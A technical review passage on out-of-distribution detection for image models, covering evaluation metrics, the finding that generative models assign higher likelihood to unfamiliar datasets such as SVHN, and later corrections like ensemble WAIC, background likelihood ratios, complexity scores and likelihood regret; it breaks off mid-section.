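# Self-supervised out-of-distribution detection: contrastive features, Mahalanobis distance and the limits of likelihood

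## Detecting unfamiliar inputs: the task, the models and the measures

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not come from the distribution behind a model's training data. Inputs that do come from it are called in-distribution (ID). Neural networks need this check because they return an answer for every input of the right size, however unfamiliar. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence in the digit it chose was 91%. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), Hodge, Paterson and Habli give the more realistic example of a self-driving car developed for the European market that encounters a Chinese traffic sign.

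A detector turns each input x into one number, the outlier score S(x), and flags the input when the score reaches a threshold. The threshold has to come from ID data. For example, *SSD* (Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal, 2021) holds back part of the training data, scores it, and sets the threshold so that the detector accepts a chosen share of it, such as 95%. OOD examples would help, but nobody can collect them for every foreign input that might turn up. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls modelling all possible unknown distributions intractable. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for comparing detectors, lists several earlier papers that nonetheless tuned their settings on the same OOD images they used for the final test.

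Zhang and colleagues also give a formal definition of OOD, which they found missing from earlier work. A distribution is OOD relative to the ID distribution if it places nearly all of its probability in a region where the ID distribution places practically none. The region consists of image-label pairs. For example, a photograph of a car labelled "car" has probability zero under a dataset of labelled animals. A detector that works from images alone receives the photograph but not the label.

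Most image detectors start from a classifier, so someone must first label every training image. A label-free detector needs only unlabelled ID images and no OOD examples. Sehwag and colleagues point out that detailed labels can be very expensive, while unlabelled data are easy to collect. A classifier may also discard the property that makes an input unfamiliar because, as Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, its training rewards only features that separate the labelled classes.

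Several methods produce a score without labels. One fits a generative model to the training images and treats a low likelihood as a sign of an OOD input. Another computes a feature vector for each image, usually from a layer near the end of a neural network, and measures how far it lies from the features of the training data. The network can learn these features without labels through contrastive learning, which pulls together the features of two altered copies of the same image and pushes apart those of different images.

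### New classes and changed appearance

An input can differ from the training data in what it shows or in how it looks. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls the first semantic shift, a change in the distribution of the classes, and the second covariate shift, a change in the distribution of the images while the classes stay the same. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as independent axes. Its example of semantic shift is a vision system encountering a bicycle, which was not among its training classes, and its example of covariate shift is the system encountering familiar objects at night.

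Most research aims to detect new classes, because a good classifier should cope with changes in appearance. A blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so a detector that rejects it has made a mistake. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions, such as medical image classification, where a cautious designer may want the system to refuse anything that deviates from the training data at all. Whether a night-time image should count as OOD therefore depends on the application.

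This distinction is especially difficult for detectors trained without labels. They can detect a new class because it changes the images as well as the labels. But covariate shift, such as dimmer light, also changes the images, and the unlabelled training set doesn't show which changes matter. According to *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), existing detectors relied mostly on covariate shift, although they were designed to find new classes. The paper also reports that a simple probabilistic model of low-level image statistics detects covariate shift almost perfectly. A high benchmark result may therefore be due in large part to differences in contrast, texture or style.

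### Near and far cases

Most of the experiments in this field use a handful of small image collections:

| Dataset | Content | Training / test images | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs in 10 classes, such as airplanes, birds and trucks | 50,000 / 10,000 | 32 × 32, colour |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs in 100 classes | 50,000 / 10,000 | 32 × 32, colour |
| SVHN | Digits from photographs of house numbers | 73,257 / 26,032 | 32 × 32, colour |
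| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 60,000 / 10,000 | 28 × 28, grey |
| FashionMNIST | Items of clothing | 60,000 / 10,000 | 28 × 28, grey |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 share no classes, though *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) describes their classes as similar. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, CIFAR-100 is the usual example of near OOD because it shows different objects photographed in much the same way. SVHN is an example of far OOD because its house numbers differ from CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles in both meaning and low-level statistics. *OpenOOD* (2022), the benchmark's first version, defines near-OOD data as differing from the ID data only in their classes, and far-OOD data as also differing obviously in appearance. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses the same grouping for CIFAR.

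For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 very diverse classes, Zhang and colleagues found no clear way to sort OOD datasets by meaning, so they sorted them by how well existing detectors did. The finding that "near" cases are harder on ImageNet is therefore true by construction. It is a real finding on CIFAR, where the grouping is based on content.

Winkens and colleagues expect near cases to be more common in practice. A system that detects disease will often receive data from patients with unusual combinations of conditions, but only rarely from a completely broken sensor. They also proposed a graded measure of nearness, because dividing cases into just near and far is crude.

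### AUROC and FPR95

Accuracy is a poor way to judge a detector, because one that accepts every input is nearly always right if OOD inputs are rare. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher outlier score than a random ID input.

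On a small sample, one can compute the AUROC by counting the pairs of one ID and one OOD input in which the OOD input scores higher. Suppose three ID inputs score 1, 2 and 4, and three OOD inputs score 3, 5 and 6, which gives nine pairs. The OOD input with score 3 scores higher than two of the ID inputs, and those with scores 5 and 6 score higher than all three. The OOD input therefore scores higher in 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 of the nine pairs, and the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A tie would count as half a pair.

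A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. An AUROC below 0.5 means that OOD inputs tend to get lower scores than in-distribution inputs. Reversing the sign of the scores would turn an AUROC of 0.1 into 0.9, but the user would have to know to do this without seeing any OOD data.

FPR95 (the false positive rate at 95% true positives) is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. Three ID scores are too few to set a 95% threshold, but accepting all three illustrates the calculation. The threshold then lies just above 4, and the detector also accepts the OOD input with score 3, which gives a false positive rate of one in three.

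Papers define FPR95 in two ways. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found that some treat ID inputs as the positive class and others treat OOD inputs as positive. Under the second convention, which Zhang and colleagues follow, the threshold is set so that the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs, and FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that it wrongly flags. For one simulated detector, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues computed an error rate of 46% under one convention and 80% under the other. The choice doesn't affect AUROC, as Hendrycks and Gimpel show, because swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the scores leaves every pairwise comparison unchanged. A practical advantage of the ID-based convention is that the threshold can be set without OOD data.

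AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so two detectors can both reach 1 even if one leaves a wide gap between ID and OOD scores and the other leaves almost none. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues would prefer the first for real use, because its performance suffers little if the threshold is slightly misplaced.

### How generative models assign likelihoods

A generative model learns a probability distribution over images. Training adjusts its parameters to maximize the average log-likelihood of the training images. The negative log-likelihood, −log p(x), can then serve as an outlier score, since it is high for improbable images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trace this proposal to Christopher Bishop in 1994. They examined three kinds of model, which obtain p(x) in different ways.

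Autoregressive models, such as PixelCNN, treat an image as a long sequence of colour values and predict each value from the ones before it:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

At each step the network gives a probability to every level the next value could take, normally 0 to 255. The exact likelihood of an image is the product of the probabilities given to the levels that occur in it, with one factor for each value in the image.

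Variational autoencoders (VAEs) assume that each image arises from a short hidden code z. A network called the decoder turns a code into a distribution over images, p(x | z), and the likelihood of an image is the average of p(x | z) over all codes, weighted by how probable each code is. That average has no tractable formula, as Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016), in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models*, explain, so one has to estimate it. The usual tool is a second network, the encoder, which proposes a distribution q(z | x) of codes that could have produced the image. It yields a lower bound:

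log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

Here E is the average over the encoder's proposed codes, so the first term is high when those codes reproduce the image well. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the distribution of proposed codes differs from the one the model assumes in general. A VAE score is an approximation, and its error can vary between images.

Normalizing flows give exact densities by another method. A flow is an invertible function f that carries an image x to a vector z = f(x) of the same length, and its designer chooses a simple distribution for z, usually a standard Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of the image:

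log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The Jacobian matrix ∂f/∂x contains the derivative of every output with respect to every input. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f stretches or shrinks a small volume around x (*Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, 2019). A one-dimensional example shows why the formula needs this second term. If z is uniform between 0 and 1, with density 1, and f(x) = 2x, then x lies between 0 and 0.5. The same total probability occupies half the length, so the density of x must be 2, which is the density of z times the stretching factor.

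A general determinant would take too long to compute for an image with thousands of values. Flows such as Glow avoid this with coupling layers. Each coupling layer leaves half of the values unchanged and uses them to compute a scale and a shift for each value in the other half. The layer is easy to invert, and its log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the scales.

A density is not a probability, which is why it can equal 2 in the small example. To get a probability from a flow, we integrate the density over a region. Because pixel values are whole numbers, researchers usually add uniform noise between 0 and 1 to each value during training. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) explains how this relates the continuous density to a likelihood for the original discrete image.

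Log-likelihoods grow with the size of the image, so authors usually report bits per dimension:

bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / D

D is the number of values in the image, which is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 for CIFAR-10. A lower figure means the image is more likely under the model. *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) interprets the figure as the number of bits that a compression scheme based on the model would need for each colour value. An uncompressed value takes 8 bits. The Glow model that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 needs 3.46 bits per value on that dataset's test images, or about 10,600 bits for an image that takes 24,576 uncompressed.

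A gap of only 0.1 bits per dimension between two CIFAR-sized images adds up to 307 bits, so the model rates one of them about 2³⁰⁷ times as likely as the other. Even so, Nalisnick and colleagues found that such a gap can favor out-of-distribution images over the training data.

### Mahalanobis distance

Detectors that work on features need a measure of how far a feature vector z lies from the ID data. Ordinary Euclidean distance from the mean treats all directions alike, although features usually vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. In its squared form, which Sehwag and colleagues use as an outlier score, it is

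(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

where μ is the mean of the ID features and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. If the features are uncorrelated, the formula reduces to a short recipe: square the deviation in each direction, divide by the variance in that direction, and add up the results. If they are correlated, one first rotates the axes to directions in which they are not.

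If two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.04, their standard deviations are 2 and 0.2. An input that deviates from the mean by (2, 0) scores 2²/4 = 1, and one that deviates by (0, 1) scores 1²/0.04 = 25. The second deviation is half as long but scores higher because it is five standard deviations rather than one. The average score for ID data equals the number of dimensions, here 2, so a score of 1 is ordinary. If the features are jointly Gaussian, only about four ID inputs in a million score above 25.

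The negative log-density of a Gaussian is half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant, so ranking inputs by their distance from a single mean is equivalent to ranking them by their likelihood under one Gaussian fitted to the features. Such a detector is therefore also a density model, but it is far simpler than Glow and measures density over learned features instead of pixels.

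## 2018: generative models score unfamiliar images above their training data

The proposal to flag low-likelihood inputs grew out of concern about neural networks in industry. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop (1994) identified novel inputs as an important source of errors in networks in routine use. He proposed a numerical measure of novelty and demonstrated it on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines. Nalisnick and colleagues explain that low-density inputs are rejected because the classifier has probably seen too few similar examples to give a reliable answer.

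Density-based detection is plausible because a density must integrate to one over all possible images, so a model that raises it on the ID data must lower it somewhere else. But Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019) point out in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* that the earlier evidence for this approach came from data with few dimensions. By 2018, flows and autoregressive models could compute exact likelihoods for images with thousands of dimensions, and Nalisnick and colleagues tested whether those likelihoods could identify OOD images.

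### House numbers under a model of animals and vehicles

They trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and computed the likelihood of SVHN's test images. Their Glow had 24 steps instead of the original's 96, to fit on one graphics processor, but modelled CIFAR-10 almost as well, needing about 0.1 bits per dimension more. They also trained Glow on small greyscale images, including NotMNIST, a collection of letters in many typefaces.

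| Glow trained on | Images scored | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN, test | 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, test | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST, test | 1.833 |
| NotMNIST | NotMNIST, test | 1.790 |
| NotMNIST | MNIST, test | 2.222 |

Lower figures mean higher likelihood, so the CIFAR-10 model assigns higher likelihood to house numbers than to the photographs it was trained on. The gap between the two test sets is 3.464 − 2.389 = 1.075 bits for each of 3,072 values, or about 3,300 bits per image. An SVHN image with the average score is therefore about 2³³⁰⁰ times as likely under the model as a CIFAR-10 image with the average score. For FashionMNIST and MNIST, the gap is 1.125 bits for each of 784 values, or about 880 bits per image.

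CIFAR-10 and SVHN are a far-OOD pair, so they should be easy to tell apart. The whole distribution of SVHN scores is shifted towards higher likelihoods, so a few odd images do not explain the result. The NotMNIST model did put the two datasets in the expected order, although their scores overlapped considerably.

The effect also depends on which dataset the model is trained on. Glow trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 a lower likelihood than SVHN, and Glow trained on MNIST gives FashionMNIST a lower likelihood than MNIST. In these cases a likelihood threshold works as intended.

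The SVHN model, trained on house numbers, encodes SVHN's test images at 2.057 bits per dimension, compared with 2.389 for the CIFAR-10 model. This is the expected result, and the difference is about 1,000 bits per image. But a likelihood detector compares different images under a single model, and that comparison is misleading.

### Other datasets and other models

A Glow model trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, also gave SVHN a higher likelihood than its own data. One trained on ImageNet gave CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN higher likelihoods than ImageNet, with SVHN the highest. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson later found a similar ordering with RealNVP, a flow that preceded Glow, in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020). Their RealNVP model, trained on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 × 64, scored both CelebA and SVHN above ImageNet.

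Nalisnick and colleagues then trained a PixelCNN and two variational autoencoders on CIFAR-10. All three assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN than to CIFAR-10, though the gap was perhaps smallest for the PixelCNN. A PixelCNN computes exact likelihoods, so the approximation error of a variational autoencoder cannot be the whole explanation. It also has no Jacobian term, so the change-of-variables formula cannot be the whole explanation either.

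Newer generative models still have this problem. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) confirmed it for rectified flows, which learn to carry noise to images along nearly straight paths. Kim (2026) was still looking for a correction for normalizing flows in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*.

### The independent report by Choi and Jang

Choi and Jang (2018) independently found the same effect in *Generative Ensembles for Robust Anomaly Detection*. They also used the likelihood of a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 to detect SVHN images and got an AUROC of 0.075, far below chance.

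The same score did well on other data, reaching 0.938 against ImageNet pictures reduced to 32 × 32 and separating CIFAR-10 perfectly from random noise. Reversing its sign would therefore fix the SVHN result but cause it to accept every noise image. On mirror images of CIFAR-10 photographs it was at chance (0.501), which is hardly a fault because mirroring a photograph doesn't change the kind of object it shows.

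Choi and Jang found the same asymmetry in variational autoencoders. The likelihood of a model trained on MNIST detected FashionMNIST perfectly, but the likelihood of a model trained on FashionMNIST detected MNIST with an AUROC of 0.404. A revised version of the paper, *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018), gives 0.423 for the second case. Both versions propose a score that also penalizes disagreement among several independently trained models.

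### Constant images and random noise

Images of a single uniform colour can receive high likelihoods, which correspond to few bits per dimension. The CIFAR-10 model of Nalisnick and colleagues assigns a uniform mid-grey image 0.589 bits per dimension, about a sixth of the figure for an average CIFAR-10 test photograph. Their FashionMNIST model assigns an all-black image 0.339. Researchers had already noticed that constant inputs often receive the highest likelihood in other generative models.

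Random noise is at the opposite extreme, at 15.773 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model and 8.686 under the FashionMNIST model. Both figures exceed the 8 bits needed to store each value uncompressed. A likelihood threshold would therefore catch a sensor that produces static but accept one that produces a blank grey frame.

### Separating latent density from volume

Nalisnick and colleagues split a flow's log-likelihood into its two terms, the latent density log p(z) and the volume term log |det ∂f/∂x|. The latent density was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, which is the correct order for detection, but the volume term was clearly higher for SVHN and outweighed that difference. In the NotMNIST model, the volume terms for NotMNIST and MNIST were almost the same, so MNIST's lower latent density gave it a lower likelihood and the detector worked.

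The volume term also dominates the ranking of images within a single dataset. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, ranked CIFAR-10's test images by their likelihood under Glow and then by each term alone. The likelihood ranking had a rank correlation of 0.9975 with the volume term's ranking and 0.588 with the latent density's, where 1 means identical rankings.

Nalisnick and colleagues also had a theoretical reason to suspect the volume term. Maximum-likelihood training favors a large determinant, which makes f sensitive to small changes in the image, whereas a lot of earlier work on neural networks penalized such sensitivity. If f can stretch distances by at most a factor L, the volume term can be as large as D log L, where D is the number of values in the image, so its upper bound increases with image size. The public code for Glow limits this growth by keeping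 the scales in the coupling layers between 0 and 1, but the failure still occurs.

To test whether the effect required the volume term, they built a constant-volume Glow, whose coupling layers shift values without scaling them. It keeps Glow's 1 × 1 convolutions, which mix the three colour values of each pixel using the same learned matrix. The determinant of such a layer depends on the learned weights and not on the image, so the volume term adds the same constant to every log-likelihood, and only the latent density can affect the ranking.

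The volume term accounts for most of the gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 scores in ordinary Glow, but removing its influence still left SVHN scoring higher than CIFAR-10's training images. Because the latent distribution is a standard Gaussian, this means that f maps SVHN images closer to the origin on average.

Two further checks on Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 made it unlikely that the gap came from an unlucky training run. Averaging the likelihoods of five models with different starting weights barely changed the gap. The scores of the two datasets also never crossed during training, so stopping earlier would not have helped.

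### The second-order expansion

Nalisnick and colleagues next asked when a foreign dataset should be expected to score higher. They approximated the log-likelihood around a point x₀ by a quadratic function:

log p(x) ≈ log p(x₀) + gᵀ(x − x₀) + ½ (x − x₀)ᵀ H (x − x₀)

Here g is the gradient of the log-likelihood at x₀, and H is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes its curvature. Let p\* be the distribution of the training data and q that of the foreign data. Averaging the quadratic over each distribution and subtracting removes the constant term:

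E_q[log p(x)] − E_p\*[log p(x)] ≈ gᵀ(μ_q − μ_p\*) + ½ Tr[H(Σ_q − Σ_p\*)]

The vectors μ are the means of the two datasets, the matrices Σ contain their average squared deviations and products of deviations from x₀, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the datasets have the same mean and x₀ is that mean, the gradient term vanishes:

E_q[log p(x)] − E_p\*[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr[H(Σ_q − Σ_p\*)]

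A positive result means that the foreign data have a higher average log-likelihood than the training data. If the log-likelihood curves downward in every direction, as a Gaussian's does, foreign data that vary less in every direction will score higher.

This can happen even when the model fits its training data perfectly, as a one-dimensional case shows. Suppose the training data follow a standard Gaussian and the model reproduces it exactly, so that H = −1. Foreign data with the same mean but a variance of 0.25 then have an advantage of ½ × (−1) × (0.25 − 1) = 0.375 in natural-log units, or 0.54 bits. Over 3,072 independent values, the advantage grows to about 1,660 bits. The formula is exact here because the log-density of a Gaussian is quadratic.

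For constant-volume Glow the volume term has no curvature, so H comes entirely from the latent Gaussian. Nalisnick and colleagues further assumed that different pixel values are uncorrelated. The difference then reduces to a sum over the three colour channels:

E_q[log p(x)] − E_p\*[log p(x)] ≈ −(1 / 2σ²) · Σ_c α_c² (V_q,c − V_p\*,c)

V is the variance in one channel added up over all 1,024 pixel positions, σ² is the variance of the latent Gaussian, and α_c is a number computed from the convolution weights. With pixel values rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, V is 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN, and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. Substituting these figures gives

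(1 / 2σ²) · (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²)

Squares cannot be negative, so apart from degenerate cases the formula gives SVHN the higher likelihood whatever weights the model learns. Replacing the Gaussian with another log-concave distribution, such as the Laplace, would not change the sign. Yet the datasets differ only modestly. In the first colour channel, a typical value deviates from its mean by about 56 of 256 brightness levels in SVHN and about 63 in CIFAR-10.

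Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance. This is consistent with the asymmetry they observed, because swapping the training and foreign datasets reverses the sign of the variance difference. It also fits their ImageNet experiment, where, among the colour datasets, ImageNet has the largest variance and the lowest likelihood, and SVHN has the smallest variance and the highest likelihood.

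### A prediction about low-contrast images

According to the formula, lowering an image's contrast should raise its likelihood. Halving every deviation from the mean divides the variance by four, so V for the first colour channel of CIFAR-10 would fall from 61.9 to about 15.5. This drop of 46.4 is almost four times the difference of 12.3 between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and the drops in the other two channels also exceed the differences between the datasets. Low-contrast CIFAR-10 images should therefore score higher than both the originals and unaltered SVHN images.

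Nalisnick and colleagues tested the direction of this effect by moving pixel values towards 128, the middle of the brightness range, which raised the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. A likelihood detector would therefore find a faded picture of a house number even harder to catch than the original, although fading doesn't make it look more like an animal or a vehicle.

The uniform grey image is the limiting case, with no contrast. The all-black image under the FashionMNIST model fits the theory less well, because black is that dataset's background colour rather than its average, and so the gradient term does not vanish.

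### Assumptions and limits

The equal-means assumption holds only roughly. SVHN's mean values all lie within the range of CIFAR-10's, but the means at a given position can differ by almost 38 brightness levels. A quadratic approximation is also reliable only near x₀, which here is the average image. The average of many photographs is a greyish blur, and individual photographs can lie far from it.

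The reduction to channel variances needs stronger assumptions still. It treats pixel values as uncorrelated, although neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. It also sets the second derivatives of f to zero, although the neural networks that compute the shifts in the coupling layers need not be linear. The formula with the three channel variances covers only constant-volume Glow. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that it does not apply to the models of Choi and Jang, whose coupling layers also scale their inputs. For the same reason, it does not cover Nalisnick and colleagues' own ordinary Glow, so the ensemble and training-time checks agree with the formula but do not test it directly.

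Kamoi and Kobayashi observe that the quadratic approximation amounts to treating the whole generative model as one Gaussian. This describes data poorly when they fall into clusters, such as FashionMNIST's shoes, bags and shirts. The centre of one broad Gaussian may lie between the clusters, where a low-variance foreign dataset can score well without resembling any of them. If each cluster has its own narrow Gaussian, a foreign dataset can score well only near the centre of a cluster, where it would resemble that cluster's images. Their experiments showed that squared distance from a centre was not the only factor.

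Lu and colleagues tested the variance explanation directly by adding faint Gaussian noise to SVHN images and scoring them with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. The average pixel variance of SVHN rose only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262, so the channel formula predicts almost no change in the scores. Instead, the ranking reversed, and the noisy SVHN images scored below CIFAR-10. The paper gives the variance of the noise as 0.0064, but the increase in pixel variance implies that 0.0064 was its standard deviation, which is less than two brightness levels.

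Lu and colleagues conclude that an expansion around the dataset mean is far too coarse to describe real images. Their experiment rules out channel variance as the explanation for ordinary Glow. It is weaker evidence against the general expression with the full matrix H, because a very small added variance can greatly lower the log-likelihood if the log-likelihood curves steeply downward in the directions the noise disturbs. Noise this faint leaves an image's contrast almost intact but makes neighbouring pixels less alike, and Kirichenko and colleagues argue that flows learn mainly these local correlations.

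## 2018 to 2026: attempts to correct the likelihood score

A generative model's likelihood reflects the training data but is also higher for smooth, low-contrast images. Most proposals since 2018 keep the generative model and change the score computed from it. Each adds an assumption about what causes this bias or how to cancel it.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

Choi and colleagues suspected that the individual models make errors on unfamiliar images. They trained five Glow models on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights and combined them in the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC):

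WAIC(x) = E_θ[log p_θ(x)] − Var_θ[log p_θ(x)]

The score uses the mean and variance across the five models, and a low score marks an image as OOD. This assumes that likelihoods from separately trained networks vary more for OOD images than for ID images. In the reported experiment, the method raised the AUROC from 0.075 to 1.00 against SVHN and from 0.756 to 0.997 against CelebA.

They found this result surprising because, in a toy experiment with ensembles of Gaussians, WAIC was highest at the centre and fell steadily with distance, as the likelihood does. Glow maps SVHN images closer to the centre than it maps CIFAR-10 images, so WAIC should have accepted the SVHN images. It rejected them because the five models disagreed more about how far from the centre they lie.

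The variance term makes this outcome fragile. In the 2018 Glow results, SVHN's average advantage was about 3,300 bits per image, or 2,300 nats. If the five models gave each CIFAR-10 image the same likelihood, a standard deviation of 48 nats on SVHN would cancel that advantage, because the variance would be 48², or about 2,300. A deviation of 48 nats is about 0.02 bits per dimension over an image's 3,072 colour values, so small differences between training runs can decide whether WAIC works.

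### A ratio against a background model

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) attributed the likelihood score's failure to image backgrounds. They assumed that an image consists of a background part x_B and a semantic part x_S that are independent, so that p(x) = p(x_B) · p(x_S). If the background dominates the product, an image of an unfamiliar object on a familiar background receives a high likelihood.

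Their remedy is a second model with the same architecture, trained on damaged copies of the ID data. The damage replaces each value with a random one with probability μ. At μ = 0.1, this affects about 307 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, which is meant to destroy the objects but preserve the general statistics. The score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

LLR(x) = log p_θ(x) − log p_θ₀(x)

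Here θ₀ denotes the background model, and a low value indicates an OOD input. If both models describe the background equally well, its contribution cancels and only the semantic part remains.

FashionMNIST fits this explanation because its images have large black areas. Under PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, an image's likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with its proportion of black pixels. The likelihood ratio raised the AUROC against MNIST from 0.089 to 0.994 on average. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, it raised the AUROC against SVHN from 0.095 to 0.931.

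Choosing μ and a penalty on large weights requires some kind of OOD data. Ren and colleagues used NotMNIST for the FashionMNIST model and greyscale CIFAR-10 images for the CIFAR-10 model. The AUROC against NotMNIST ranged from 0.358 to 0.798 over nine combinations of the settings, although they describe the settings as easy to tune. When they tuned the FashionMNIST model without any foreign dataset, using ID images with 2% of their pixels altered, it still reached an AUROC of 0.958 against MNIST.

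Their main application was identifying bacteria from DNA. A classifier trained on known bacteria will also receive sequences from unknown ones, which make up 60–80% of genomic sequences according to estimates they cite. They trained a recurrent network on fragments of 250 DNA letters from ten bacterial classes discovered before 2011, and tested it on 60 classes discovered after 2016. They used another 60 classes, discovered in between, for tuning.

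The likelihood had an AUROC of only 0.626. It depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a fragment, which varies widely among bacteria but is a poor guide to whether the fragment contains the patterns of a known class. The likelihood ratio largely removed this dependence and reached 0.755, compared with 0.695 for an ensemble of 20 classifiers trained with labels. Detection was easier for classes genetically distant from the training classes (the correlation between distance and AUROC was 0.57).

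### Subtracting the compressed file size

A smooth image is also easy to compress. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) compared the likelihoods of images from many datasets with the sizes of their losslessly compressed files. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.90 or stronger. File size alone (AUROC 0.077) detected SVHN about as badly as Glow's likelihood did (0.083).

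They also varied complexity directly by averaging random noise over ever larger blocks. The likelihood rose step by step as the noise became coarser, and it was highest when each image had become a single colour. Their correction subtracts the compressed size:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) / D − L(x)

L(x) is the file size in bits per colour value, and a high S marks an image as OOD. If a compressor needed 4.4 bits per value for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 2.9 for a house number, Glow's averages of 3.46 and 2.39 bits would give scores of −0.94 and −0.51. The house number now gets the higher OOD score because Glow saves fewer bits on it relative to the compressor.

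A compressor implicitly assigns an image the probability 2 to the power of minus its compressed size in bits. The score is therefore also a likelihood ratio, with a general-purpose compressor in place of the trained background model. Using it this way assumes that the compressor does not favor any kind of image and that its file sizes track the same complexity that distorts the likelihood.

With Glow and the FLIF compressor, the score reached 0.950 against SVHN and 0.736 against CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 result is inflated because Serrà and colleagues took their in-distribution scores from training images. CIFAR-10's own test images scored 0.618 against those training images, so part of the apparent detection of CIFAR-100 reflects the difference between training images and new ones. With PixelCNN++, this effect almost disappeared (0.514), and the CIFAR-100 result was only 0.535.

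The score has no parameters to tune, but its performance can depend heavily on the compressor. A Glow model trained on FashionMNIST detected MNIST with an AUROC of 0.997 using FLIF and 0.493 using JPEG2000.

### Likelihood regret

Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, found that these corrections transfer poorly to VAEs. On a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, the background ratio detected SVHN with an AUROC of only 0.265. With PNG compression, the complexity score reached 0.912 on SVHN but only 0.032 on random noise. Noise compresses badly, so subtracting its large file size outweighed the VAE's likelihood gap between noise and CIFAR-10, which was only about a third as large as Glow's.

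Their alternative starts from the distribution of codes that the encoder proposes for an image. They keep the decoder fixed, search for the distribution q that suits this one image best, and measure the improvement in the lower bound on the log-likelihood:

LR(x) = max_q L(x, q) − L(x, q_encoder)

The encoder has learned to produce good codes for ID images, so further search should improve those codes only a little. Its code for an unfamiliar image is likely to be poor, which makes the regret large. The lower bound equals log p(x) minus the mismatch between q and the true distribution of codes. Since log p(x) is the same in both terms of the regret, it cancels, so likelihood regret measures the encoder's error and a high likelihood does not in itself affect it.

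Likelihood regret raised the AUROC from 0.193 to 0.875 for a model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, and from 0.201 to 0.988 for one trained on FashionMNIST and tested against MNIST. The CIFAR-10 model reached only 0.714 against CelebA and 0.691 against LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to textures similar to CIFAR-10's. The method also depends on the narrow code, which limits how far the search can adapt to one image. When they let the search adjust the decoder too, the model could fit almost anything, and the AUROC against SVHN fell to 0.195.

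### Density of states estimation

A flow's log-likelihood is the sum of a latent density term and a volume term, so an image can have a typical log-likelihood even when both terms are unusual. For example, if the terms are typically −4 and 10 for ID images, an image with −6 and 12 has the same sum.

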